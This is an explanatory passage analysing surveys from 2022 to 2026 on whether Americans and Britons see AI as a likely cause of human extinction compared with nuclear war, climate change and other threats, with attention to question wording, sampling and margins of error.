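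For the second poll, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence and moved the question about a pause after those about extinction. It also added eight threats besides AI, partly taken from answers to an earlier open-ended question. The poll first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then how likely each threat was to end the human race. It asked about concern only if people had not answered "impossible", so respondents no longer had to accept that AI could end humanity.

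The result was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. Another 10% thought it impossible for AI to end humanity. The survey company Conjointly asked the same question and got similar results, which is some evidence that people's answers don't depend on whatever they have just read.

The other answers did change, though. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that the research group has since updated, lists 40% of respondents as not concerned in the first poll and 47% in the second. The 47% must include some of the people who answered "impossible", since the figures would otherwise add up to more than 100%. Sampling error doesn't easily explain a seven-point rise. Some people who would have been unsure in the first poll probably used the new option to dismiss the idea. Among those who took a side, the share who were concerned fell from 53%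 to 49%.

The matching 46% also doesn't prove that the original question order had no effect, because YouGov changed several things at once and the effects could have cancelled out. Removing the warning about profound risks may have lowered concern, while opening with several questions about the end of humanity may have raised it.

YouGov separately tested the wording of the pause question by randomly giving each respondent one of three versions. Support for a pause was 57% with a plain version, 61% with the original, and 60% with one that added the critics' case against the letter. With roughly 330 people per version, the margin of error on a difference is about 7.5 points, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

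### Concern and likelihood

The table gives the percentage of respondents who were at least somewhat concerned about each threat ending humanity, and the percentage who thought it at least somewhat likely to do so.

| | Concerned | Rank by concern | Likely | Rank by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66 | joint 1st | 70 | 1st |
| World war | 66 | joint 1st | 67 | 2nd |
| A pandemic | 53 | 3rd | 56 | 4th |
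| Climate change | 52 | 4th | 53 | 5th |
| Artificial intelligence | 46 | 5th | 44 | 7th |
| An act of God | 42 | 6th | 62 | 3rd |
| An asteroid impact | 37 | 7th | 50 | 6th |
| A global inability to have children | 31 | 8th | 36 | 8th |
| An alien invasion | 25 | 9th | 25 | 9th |

YouGov's article on the survey omits the likelihood figures for pandemics, climate change and asteroids. Those figures come from a radio station's summary, 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown*, and are less certain, although the station's other six figures match YouGov's. AI's seventh place doesn't depend on the station's figures, because YouGov's article placed AI just above the two threats that the fewest people thought likely.

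AI ranked fifth by concern, six points behind climate change and four points ahead of an act of God. The first gap is fairly secure and the second less so. If worry about one threat were unrelated to worry about another, the margin of error on the gap between two shares of this size would be about 4.4 points. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller, since people who worry about one threat tend to worry about others too.

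The two rankings differ mainly because the share for an act of God drops by 20 points from likelihood to concern and the share for asteroids drops by 13. AI's share is almost the same in both columns. At least a fifth of respondents therefore thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity but were not concerned about it. Some of them may have believed that God will end the world and not feared it. The missing time limit more naturally explains the drop for asteroids, because someone who expects a huge asteroid to hit the Earth eventually can call extinction likely without worrying about it now.

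AI was the only one of the nine threats that more people were concerned about than thought likely. The difference is two points and may be chance, but another poll had a similar pattern. In March 2023 the polling company Public First asked 2,052 Americans about seven dangers over the next 50 years. According to AI Impacts, 56% were worried about AI, which ranked it sixth, and 28% saw a real risk that it could cause a breakdown of civilisation, which ranked it last. People can reasonably worry about an unlikely disaster if it would be terrible enough. Those who said they were worried may also have had other harms from AI in mind, such as unemployment.

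### Age and use of AI

Among adults under 30, 60% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. That gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, since its margin of error would be nine or ten points even if each group had only about 200 people. YouGov also found a strong age effect in the much larger first poll.

But the gap has little to do with AI in particular, since it was about as large for climate change, asteroids, an alien invasion, an act of God and a global inability to have children. Among young adults, 30% also thought it at least somewhat likely that humanity would end within ten years, compared with 13% of the oldest group. Concern about extinction in general differed even more, at 62% of young adults and 29% of the oldest group.

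Concern about nuclear weapons and world war did not vary with age. About two thirds of every age group were concerned about nuclear weapons, so AI was only about six points behind them among the under-30s, but about 36 points behind among people aged 65 and over. A single national ranking does not show this difference. Age differences were much smaller when YouGov asked Americans in 2025 to pick up to three threats, partly because a young person who worries more about nearly everything can show it when rating each threat separately, but can still pick only three from a list.

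People who used AI tools were also more worried about AI. Of those who used them somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 37% of those who never did. One explanation is that people became worried when they saw what the tools could do. Another is that frequent users were mostly young. The other results fit this second explanation well because they are close to the pattern by age. Frequent users and people who never used AI were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), but those who never used AI were less concerned about some of the other threats. YouGov's article does not compare users and non-users of the same age, which is the comparison needed to distinguish the two explanations.

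The difference between users and non-users could also have affected the 46%. People who join an internet panel presumably try new software more readily than others. YouGov weighted the sample by age, education, party and several other characteristics, but not by use of AI. If panel members were more likely to use AI than other Americans of the same age and education, the national figure would be somewhat too high.

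### Extinction in general and extinction from one cause

Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the possible end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. The share was higher for five of the nine specific causes it then asked about, including AI at 46%. This is odd, because anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should presumably be concerned that humanity will end.

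YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In symbols,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

for any events A and B. With A as "humanity ends" and B as "AI is the cause", extinction from AI cannot be more probable than extinction. YouGov's explanation was that mentioning a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned, even when a screening question has removed those who think it impossible.

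The figure for AI is weak evidence of this inconsistency, since it was only three points above the figure for general concern about humanity ending. Nuclear weapons provide much stronger evidence, since at least 23% of respondents must have been concerned about them ending humanity without saying that they were concerned about humanity ending. The inconsistency is larger across all nine threats. Only 17% of respondents were not concerned about any of them, so 83% were concerned about at least one, and at least 40% must have answered the general question differently from at least one of the specific ones.

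Many people were therefore inconsistent, but it is less clear that they committed the conjunction fallacy. The fallacy is about probability, and these questions measured concern. The answers about likelihood don't settle the matter, because only one of the two questions had a time limit. 51% of respondents thought the end of humanity at least somewhat likely within a thousand years, while 70% thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to cause it at any time. A person could consistently expect a nuclear war to kill everyone, but only after the thousand years had passed.

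The order of the questions is a simpler explanation. People answered the general question first, perhaps without thinking about how humanity might end. The list then reminded them of nuclear weapons, and they became more worried. Changing one's mind after a reminder is not a logical error. YouGov could have tested this by repeating the general question at the end, or by asking half the sample about the specific causes first.

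Some people may also have answered an easier question, for example by reporting how they felt about nuclear weapons when asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race. Billet, who has studied Americans' beliefs about the end of the world, told the German broadcaster DW that some people take "the end" to mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the planet. YouGov's wording, "the end of the human race on Earth", is more exact, but respondents may still have read it loosely.

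Surveys in 2026 produced a similar result. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on…*, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In a separate survey that spring, 45% were concerned that AI would. The first figure should have been higher, because "a technology" includes nuclear weapons as well as AI. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but its direction fits YouGov's explanation.

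### How researchers order the threats

80,000 Hours thought some of the public's concerns were "off base". It ranked AI and catastrophic pandemics as the world's most pressing problems. It judged extinction from climate change unlikely and extinction from asteroids even less likely, citing an estimate of about one in a million for asteroids by the philosopher Toby Ord, one of its advisers. It also considered extinction from infertility or an alien invasion quite unlikely, and didn't know how to assess an act of God.

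YouGov's question set no time limit, but that does not easily justify the public's view of asteroids. Ord's estimate covers the next hundred years. If the chance stayed the same in every century, it would add up to only about 1% over a million years, so an asteroid becomes a likely cause of extinction only over tens of millions of years. Some of the 50% who thought it at least somewhat likely may have been thinking on that scale, but probably not many.

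80,000 Hours' list reflects not only how dangerous problems are but also whether they get less attention than they deserve, which the organisation gave as one reason its order differed from the public's. Climate change could therefore be a bigger danger than its place on such a list suggests. 80,000 Hours also noted that climate change might make other extinction threats worse, and wondered whether the public knew that engineered pandemics seem more dangerous than natural ones.

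*Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, points out that for a threat to cause extinction, humanity would also have to fail to learn about it and respond well enough. But the review also says that some catastrophes would be too large to avoid or defend against, and it expects new technology to make more devastating weapons possible. This gives researchers reason to worry about technologies that don't exist yet, whereas the public may be judging AI mostly by what it can already do.

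The public's ranking by concern was closer to the researchers' ranking than its ranking by likelihood was. The five threats that concerned people most are all ones that humans can cause or make worse, while an act of God, asteroids and aliens ranked lower. By likelihood, an act of God and asteroids both moved above AI. Of AI, climate change and asteroids, 80,000 Hours ranks AI highest and asteroids lowest. The public ranked climate change highest of the three on both measures, with AI second by concern and asteroids second by likelihood.

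### General worry or a forecast

Much of the survey suggests that respondents were expressing a general level of worry. This weakens comparisons with researchers, which assume that respondents were estimating risks. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine threats, including an alien invasion, and 17% were concerned about none. If concern about each threat were independent, multiplying the shares together would give less than 0.1% concerned about all nine and about 0.3% concerned about none. Some threats are obviously related, such as nuclear weapons and world war, but asteroids and infertility have no similar connection. Some people evidently worry about most things, or at least give similar answers to most questions.

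The answers about likelihood don't look much like forecasts either. The nine shares add up to 463%, so respondents rated an average of about 4.6 threats as at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. This is possible if "somewhat likely" means a chance of 10% or so, but makes no sense if it means "more likely than not".

A survey from the year before suggests that people use "somewhat likely" loosely. YouGov's *Extinction* (2022) asked Americans how many years it would take for humans to die out. Only 7% said less than a century, and 27% gave some figure up to a thousand years. In April 2023, 18% thought the end of humanity was at least somewhat likely within ten years. Events in between may have made people gloomier, but the form of the question probably matters more. The 2022 question asked for a single best guess, while in 2023 people could call extinction somewhat likely within a decade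 and still expect humanity to last much longer.

A stricter question about AI also produced much lower figures. In its own April poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov's 44% came from a question with weaker wording and no time limit.

Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI also vary widely between polls. In March 2023, Public First offered people six possible answers, and the median was a 1% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction within a hundred years. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median was 15%. Its poll was about the Center for AI Safety's statement, published days earlier, and this may have raised the answers. Even so, estimates that differ fifteenfold within three months are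 unlikely to reflect firm beliefs.

General worry cannot explain the order of the threats, though. The 10% of respondents who were concerned about every threat added ten points to each one's share. Without those ten points, AI's share would be 36%, still in fifth place, and an alien invasion's would be 15%.

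## The United States in April 2023: choosing the single most likely cause

Rethink Priorities asked a single-choice question on 14 April 2023, and AI came last of the five named threats. Because each respondent could give only one answer, general worry could not raise every threat's share.

### The sample

For *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) recruited 2,523 American adults through Prolific and kept the 2,444 who completed the survey and passed two attention checks. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so an interest in AI should not have affected who took part. Respondents earned £0.75 for about five minutes' work.

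The researchers set no quotas for age, party or anything else, so they relied on their statistical model to make the results representative. They divided the adult population into small cells, each a combination of characteristics such as age, education, party and state, and averaged the model's predictions across the cells:

national share = Σ(Nⱼ × pⱼ) / ΣNⱼ

Here Nⱼ is the number of adults in cell j, and pⱼ is the predicted share of them who would give a particular answer. Many cells contain few respondents or none, so the model uses data from similar cells to predict their answers. The cell sizes came from Census Bureau data, except for the party breakdown, which the researchers estimated from a large election study.

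An online poll cannot reach people who never use the internet, who made up about 7% of American adults in 2021. Their absence can hardly explain AI's low share. If 4% of everyone else chose AI, about 60% of the people offline would have to choose it for the national figure to reach 8%. Elsey and Moss also weighted the sample by how often people went online, and the results barely changed.

### AI in last place

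The question about the most likely cause of extinction had no time frame. The table gives the estimated percentage of American adults who would choose each threat and the margin of error for a simple random sample of the same size.

| | Share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 42 | 2.0 |
| Climate change | 27 | 1.8 |
| An asteroid impact | 9 | 1.1 |
| A pandemic | 8 | 1.1 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4 | 0.8 |

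The figures for climate change and asteroids come from a reader's comment on the online version of Rethink Priorities' report. One of the researchers discussed them in a reply and did not dispute them. The five shares add up to 90%, so the remaining 10% of respondents presumably gave a less specific answer, such as some other cause.

The margins in the table are somewhat too small. Elsey and Moss calculated a 95% interval for each estimate, which is the narrowest range with a 95% chance, under their model, of containing the true figure. One interval from their next survey was about 30% wider than the simple formula would give. If the same applies here, AI's share was between about 3% and 5%. AI still clearly ranks last, because even the wider margin on its four-point gap behind pandemics is less than two points. Asteroids and pandemics were too close to rank.

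If question order had any effect, it should have increased the share who chose AI, because respondents answered two questions about extinction from AI before they reached the list. Most respondents also thought AI could become powerful, with 67% saying it was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people.

The researcher who replied to the comment acknowledged that AI might be many people's second choice. Even if everyone who did not put AI first had ranked it second, it would still have come last with 4%. The poll therefore shows that few people considered AI the greatest threat, but not how far behind the others they placed it.

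An estimated 6% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 3% of Democrats. Climate change may explain the difference, as it may in the American list results of August 2025. Elsey and Moss suggest that some Republicans who did not choose climate change chose AI instead.

The same reader compared the public's choices with predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, where AI came first with 46% and climate change had 7%. The Metaculus figures estimated the chance that each cause would be responsible if a global catastrophe happened, so they are not comparable with shares of respondents. They also came from separate questions and added up to 126%, which is impossible if a catastrophe has only one cause. The researcher thought the difference in ranks might still mean something, since AI was at the top of the Metaculus list and the bottom of the public's.

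### Why 4%, 9% and 22% are consistent

In the same survey, 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within the next ten years, and 22% thought this of the next fifty years. At least 18% must therefore have held the fifty-year view but not chosen AI from the list.

These people's answers were consistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% from AI and 30% from nuclear war might call extinction from AI moderately likely, but should still choose nuclear war as the most likely cause. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely from any cause can still choose AI as the most likely one. The 4% measures how AI compares with the other threats, while the 9% and 22% measure how likely people think extinction from AI is.

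People might also have hidden a belief that AI could cause extinction, for fear of sounding foolish. People who won't admit to a belief may still attribute it to others, so Elsey and Moss asked respondents to guess how many Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% who expressed the belief themselves. Some people may have understated their own fears or overestimated other people's. Even if reluctance had halved AI's share on the list, doubling it to correct for this would only have brought AI level with pandemics.

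### Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement

Seven weeks later, on 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults about the Center for AI Safety's new statement, which names AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. The results were similar when the question asked about support instead of agreement, with 58% supporting the statement and 22% opposing it.

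Other pollsters used the same sentence. AI Impacts lists a YouGov poll from the same week, in which 55% agreed. YouGov's July poll of voters, in which 70% agreed, was for the AI Policy Institute, a new think tank that advocates oversight of AI to prevent catastrophes. The institute's *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI as new institute launches* (2023) announced both the poll and the think tank. In Britain, Public First's *AI safety* reports that 48% agreed. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 40% of students agreed.

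The last column of the table leaves out people who were neutral or did not know.

| | Respondents | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) | Agree, among those who took a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 | 59 | 26 | 69 |
| American adults, 5 June 2023 | 2,000 | 55 | 18 | 75 |
| American voters, 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 | 70 | 11 | 86 |
| British public, 2023 | – | 48 | 12 | 80 |
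| Harvard undergraduates, April 2024 | 273 | about 40 | – | – |

Among British people with an opinion, 80% agreed, which is within the American range. The British public looks much less enthusiastic than Americans only when the undecided are included. The two American polls of early June also differ more in how many people disagreed than in how many agreed.

The July figure is harder to explain. Opinion may have changed in six weeks, but the survey also covered voters rather than all adults and included many other questions about the dangers of AI. If respondents answered those first, they may have been more willing to agree. The think tank's interest in a high figure is another reason not to treat 70% as the best estimate.

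The Harvard result has a margin of error of about six points, so chance cannot explain why it is so low. Interest in AI doesn't explain it either. Computer science students were overrepresented, and students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree, so a more representative sample might have agreed even less. Age may partly explain the result. In Rethink Priorities' June poll, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, although a majority still agreed. Before a Harvard talk on extinction from AI in March 2026, Kestin and Soares found 93% agreement among attendees, but people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of the public.

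The statement's publicity seems to have had little effect on how much Americans worried about AI from day to day. Between April and June, the share who said they did not worry at all about its negative effects fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. This is only weak evidence against news of the statement having caused most of AI's rise in the British poll that week, because everyday worry is a different measure and may respond more slowly.

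### Estimates of extinction from AI by 2100

In the June survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, the mean was 26%, and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults (interval 11.1% to 14.6%) would answer exactly zero.

An invented example shows how one set of answers can produce these figures. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 93. The most common answer is 1%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 15%. The mean is 26%, because the three highest answers make up almost three quarters of the total. The real distribution has a similar shape, with many answers close to zero and a long tail of high ones. A headline saying that Americans see a 26% chance of extinction would therefore describe the views of few Americans. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution instead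 of one number.

The answers also depended heavily on the answer format. In April, when people chose from descriptions in words, 66% said extinction from AI was "not at all likely". In June, when they could enter any percentage, far fewer gave zero. The two questions covered different periods, but many people who say "not at all likely" probably mean a small chance rather than none. Rethink Priorities also doubts that everyone who gives a percentage understands exactly what it implies.

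The median of 15% can't be used to rank AI without comparable estimates for other threats, because the same people might have given nuclear war 30% or 5%. Rethink Priorities suggested that future surveys ask for the probabilities of several extinction threats, which would measure both how likely people think each one is and how they rank them.

In March 2023, Public First asked Americans who put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% why they did so. According to AI Impacts, the most common reason, given by 53%, was that something else, such as climate change or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy human civilisation. A greater danger from nuclear war does not make AI safer, so this reason does not itself justify a low estimate. Some respondents evidently compared AI with other threats when asked about AI alone.

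### Reasons for disagreeing

To find out why a quarter of Americans disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, Rethink Priorities recruited a new sample of about 1,100 people, asked them whether they agreed and had them explain their answer in their own words. The researchers then sorted the explanations of the 31% who disagreed, allowing each to count under several headings. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives these percentages of the people who disagreed:

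| Reason | % |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6 |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8 |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0 |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9 |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6 |

The 36% who put other priorities first made up about 11% of the whole sample. Many objected to the comparison, including one who wrote of AI, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention. One suggested the resources going to AI should go to climate change and social movements instead.

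Among those who disagreed with the statement, 43.3% of the younger half put other priorities first, compared with 27.8% of the older half. This may help explain why young adults disagreed most often, even though they had been the most concerned about AI ending humanity in YouGov's April poll. They were also more concerned about climate change, and may have resented a list of global priorities that left it out. But the age difference comes from an exploratory analysis of only 342 people and needs confirming.

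People who said that AI was not yet a threat often considered that reason enough not to prioritize it. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not even take dictation reliably. Another recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. This objection has probably weakened most since 2023, because it depended on what AI could do at the time. Rethink Priorities' press release *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) understates how common the objection was. Its figure of 7.9% includes only people who said both that AI was not yet a threat and that other priorities mattered more.

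The reasons people write down may not be what led to their answers. Someone who instinctively dislikes the statement may cite nuclear war because they have just read about it there. The 36% is therefore better evidence of which objections come easily to people than of what would change their minds.

### What "alongside" means

AI's apparent last place in the April survey is compatible with the June survey, in which Americans seemed to put it beside nuclear war. The two surveys had different respondents, but if their estimates applied at the same time, at least 55% of adults would have agreed with the statement without considering AI the most likely cause of extinction.

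Whether that is a contradiction depends on how people understood "alongside". Rethink Priorities distinguishes three readings: AI is just as important as pandemics and nuclear war, it is in roughly the same class, or it is one of the risks that the world should deal with. Only the first conflicts with ranking AI well below nuclear war, and not strictly, because likelihood is only one reason to give a danger priority.

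Researchers also read the sentence differently. Hirabayashi and colleagues used its exact words in their questionnaire, but in their summary they wrote that students wanted extinction risk from AI treated "with the same urgency as pandemics and nuclear war". That is a stronger claim than the students had agreed to. Most people who agreed with the sentence probably had one of the weaker readings in mind, since far more people agreed with it than chose AI from the list. Many of those who disagreed seem to have been rejecting the strongest reading.

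A poll for the American magazine The Argument also found that a quarter of voters thought AI could cause human extinction but did not rank it as an important issue. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The two-issue limit made voters choose between concerns, which they don't have to do when agreeing with a statement.

### Importance ratings in 2024 and 2025

Rethink Priorities is not known to have repeated the single-choice question. Its closest later comparison is *Pulse*, a survey series in which Americans rate how important it is to tackle each of ten problems. The ratings cannot update the 4% figure because the question is not about extinction and the list includes cancer research and mental health. However, they measure priority more directly than agreement with a statement does.

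In the first wave, from July to September 2024, AI risk and pandemic preparedness were both in the bottom half of the ten causes. The order hardly changed in the second wave, from February to April 2025. Rethink Priorities reports that nuclear weapons came fourth, with an average rating of 8.3 out of 10, and that climate change tied for last with the welfare of farmed animals, at 7.4. AI risk therefore ranked between nuclear weapons and climate change. A separate group of respondents rated their support for donations to each cause, and AI risk and nuclear weapons tied for last. People may consider nuclear war an important problem without believing that a charity can do much about it.

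Climate change had almost seven times AI's share in April 2023, yet it came below AI in these ratings, probably mainly because the parties disagree about climate change. In 2024 Democrats gave it an average of 8.7 and Republicans gave it 5.8, while Jacomassi notes in *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?* that ratings of AI risk were fairly consistent across parties. A single-choice question favours a threat that many people put first, even if many others dismiss it. An average also includes the low ratings, which pull climate change below AI, a threat that few Americans put first but both parties consider fairly important.

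## Threats people name without a list, 2022 to 2026

The surveys covered so far all named AI to respondents, either in the question or in a list. Two organisations have asked people to write down threats to humanity from memory. The Existential Risk Observatory has done this five times in the United States since December 2022, and the share naming AI rose from 7% to 34%. Rethink Priorities did it once in Britain, in the summer of 2024, and estimated that 9% named AI. Its sample was much larger than the Observatory's, and unlike the Observatory, it also published shares for the other main threats.

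### The Observatory's American series

The Observatory counts people as "aware" of the danger if any of the three events they write down involves AI or something close to it, such as robots. The table's last column gives the margin of error for each change.

| | Respondents | Named AI (%) | Change | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | about 350 | 7 | | |
| April 2023 | 350 | 12 | +5 | 4.3 |
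| April 2024 | about 300 | 15 | +3 | 5.3 |
| December 2025 | about 300 | 24 | +9 | 6.3 |
| Summer 2026 | about 300 | 34 | +10 | 7.2 |

The Existential Risk Observatory had published the 34% figure by 19 August 2026, before attention to AI risk surged that September.

The Observatory gives its sample size as 300, but the first two waves were larger. Both were experiments on news coverage, in which people answered the question before and after reading or watching an item about the dangers of AI. The series uses only their first answers. The April 2023 wave had 350 American participants, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes the wave before it as ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands. Seven of the news items were in English and three in Dutch, which suggests 350 Americans and 150 Dutch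 people. The unrounded American result, 6.9%, supports this, because it matches 24 people out of 350 but no whole number of people out of 300.

The latest rise, from 24% to 34%, is 2.7 times its standard error of about 3.7 points. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 150 tries. The rise from 12% to 15% is only about one standard error, and chance would produce a difference that large roughly three times in ten. The other two rises, from 7% to 12% and from 15% to 24%, are too large for chance to explain easily, and the overall rise from 7% to 34% is too large to be sampling error.

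The Observatory also suggested, more tentatively, that awareness was rising faster than in the previous two years. AI gained about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and about 1.25 points a month over the next eight months or so. But both rates depend on the December 2025 figure. If that figure was a little too low, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast. Allowing for this, the difference between the two rates is about 1.4 standard errors, so the acceleration may not be real.

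The British list surveys left open whether AI's jump to 17% in June 2023 was just a reaction to that week's headlines about the Center for AI Safety's statement. In the American series, AI had already gained five points by April 2023, more than a month before the statement, and its share had not fallen back by April 2024. The Observatory attributed the gain to news coverage after the release of ChatGPT. (It called the increase "a growth of 178 percent", but the new share was 178% of the old one, so the growth was 78%.) Americans may have behaved differently from the British, but these results fit a lasting change better than a brief scare.

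### How far to trust the level

The Observatory calls its measurement rough. It says that some participants do not take all the questions seriously and that some contradict themselves, and it does not consider the 34% "by itself" a very meaningful number. It trusts the trend more, which is reasonable if careless answers are about as common in each wave, as they should be, because they would then mostly cancel out when the waves are compared.

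The make-up of the sample is a bigger problem. The Observatory recruits any American adult on Prolific who is fluent in English, and apparently does not weight the answers. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, warned in a comment on the first study that unweighted Prolific samples are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% of the participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

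In YouGov's polls, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points between 2023 and 2026, while the share among conservatives hardly changed. A sample with too many liberals would therefore exaggerate the national rise, perhaps by a lot, even if its political lean stayed the same. People who earn money by answering surveys online may also have come across AI sooner and more often than other Americans.

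Comparing the Observatory's results with YouGov's list surveys also suggests that the Observatory's figure for AI is too high for the whole country. In August and September 2025, 16% and then 12% of Americans picked AI from YouGov's list. Three months later, 24% of the Observatory's respondents named it without a list. Part of the gap arises because YouGov's respondents made about two picks each, while the Observatory asks for three answers. Scaling YouGov's figures up to three picks gives 23% and 18%. These are close to the Observatory's figure, but judging by what happened in Britain, a question without a list should produce a lower figure for AI than one with a list.

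### Britain in the summer of 2024

Rethink Priorities was asked to include a question like the Observatory's in *Pulse*, its large American survey, but sorting so many written answers would have taken too long and cost too much. Instead, it ran a short survey in Great Britain from 31 July to 2 August 2024. Participants earned £0.30 for about two minutes' work and did not learn the subject until they had started. Of the 1,496 who began, the researchers excluded 35 who lived in Northern Ireland, four who failed an attention check and five who wrote nonsense or nothing, leaving 1,452.

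Respondents were asked to list what they considered the three most likely causes of human extinction within 100 years. Prolific set quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Rethink Priorities then weighted the answers to match the population on age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election. It used raking, which adjusts the weights to match one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample matches on all of them. Weighting by vote should correct much of the political lean that Wildeford warned about.

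Respondents named climate change most often (58%), followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), cosmic events such as asteroid strikes and solar flares (25%), natural disasters (10%) and AI (9%). The one-point gap between natural disasters and AI is too small to rank one above the other.

Rethink Priorities noted that its 9% was close to the 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people in the Observatory's first study. Those figures were from December 2022, though, and the American one had reached 15% by April 2024. The Observatory's later figure for Britain is much further from 9%. *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, puts awareness at 19% in both Britain and the Netherlands by the Observatory's measure. PauseAI gives no date but lists the figure beside the American 15%, so the British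 survey probably took place in 2024 as well.

The two British surveys therefore differ by ten points, as much as the largest change between consecutive surveys in the American series, even though they asked nearly the same question, possibly in the same year. With 300 respondents, the margin of error on 19% would be about 4.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Differences in weighting and in how answers were sorted probably each explain part of it. Rethink Priorities' estimate is the better guide to British opinion because its sample was larger and weighted. Rethink Priorities is not known to have repeated the survey, so there is no British trend to compare with the American one.

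### Sorting the answers

To group answers such as "the planet getting too hot" and "global warming" together, Rethink Priorities drew up 18 categories of threat, plus one for other answers and one for nonsense, based partly on a pilot study. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, chose a category for each answer and rated how well the answer fitted. The model was then given the answer again, with the chosen category and its definition, and judged whether the choice was right. A person then reviewed every answer, sorted by category and by these ratings to make doubtful cases easy to find, and confirmed or changed its category.

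The researchers counted rising sea levels as climate change, hurricanes as natural disasters, and drought as famine and water shortage. The pandemic category included "diseases" but not cancer, and the nuclear weapons category included nuclear war but not nuclear accidents. Like the Observatory, Rethink Priorities put "technology" in its own category rather than counting it as AI. Some people who wrote "technology" must have meant AI, so both organisations probably undercount it slightly. The Observatory does count "computers" as AI.

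How researchers group answers can change the ranking. Climate change came first among the British public when Rethink Priorities counted nuclear weapons separately from "war and mass violence", which included answers such as "war" and "World War Three". Combined, the two categories reached 75% and overtook climate change, which reached 65% when the researchers added pollution and other environmental problems.

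AI's rank also depends on whether nuclear weapons are counted separately from war. If 75% named war of some kind and 42% named nuclear weapons, at least 33% must have named war in general, which puts war above cosmic events. AI then ranks no higher than seventh, behind climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics, war, cosmic events and natural disasters. Merging nuclear weapons with war moves AI up to sixth at best.

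### Who named what

Rethink Priorities tested how sex, age, education, ethnicity and vote were related to whether people named four of the threats: nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI. It used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Men were clearly more likely than women to name nuclear weapons and less likely to name climate change. They also seemed somewhat more likely to name AI, but the data are compatible with no difference.

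Older people named climate change less often, but the effect was modest. The regression coefficient was −0.07 in log odds for every five years of age, which lowers the odds of naming it by about 24% for a 20-year age gap. If 58% of people at one age named climate change, about 51% of people 20 years older would. Education made a difference only for nuclear weapons, which more educated people named more often.

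Respondents who were neither white nor Asian were less likely than white respondents to name climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics, but if anything more likely to name AI.

Voters for Reform UK tended to name AI more often than other voters did. Rethink Priorities had not expected this, because Reform's manifesto notably raised no concerns about AI, and it advised treating the result with caution. Its best guess was that Reform voters named climate change much less often, which left room among their three answers for a less obvious threat. The same thing may have happened among American Republicans choosing from lists. Rethink Priorities proposed checking this by asking people to rate each threat separately. If Reform voters were still the most worried about AI, the limit of three answers could not be the reason.

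### Threats named together

The threats people name together might show whether those who fear AI have a more general outlook, such as a distrust of technology. But these combinations are hard to interpret because respondents can give only three answers. Anyone who names AI has only two left, so the limit itself tends to make people who name one threat less likely to name each of the others.

Rethink Priorities tried to remove this effect in two ways. It transformed the answers of the 1,302 people who had named exactly three threats so that each threat counted relative to the average of all threats, which reduces the built-in negative link. It also shuffled the whole data set 1,000 times, without changing how often each threat was mentioned or how many threats each person named, and checked which pairs of threats occurred unusually often or rarely compared with the shuffled versions.

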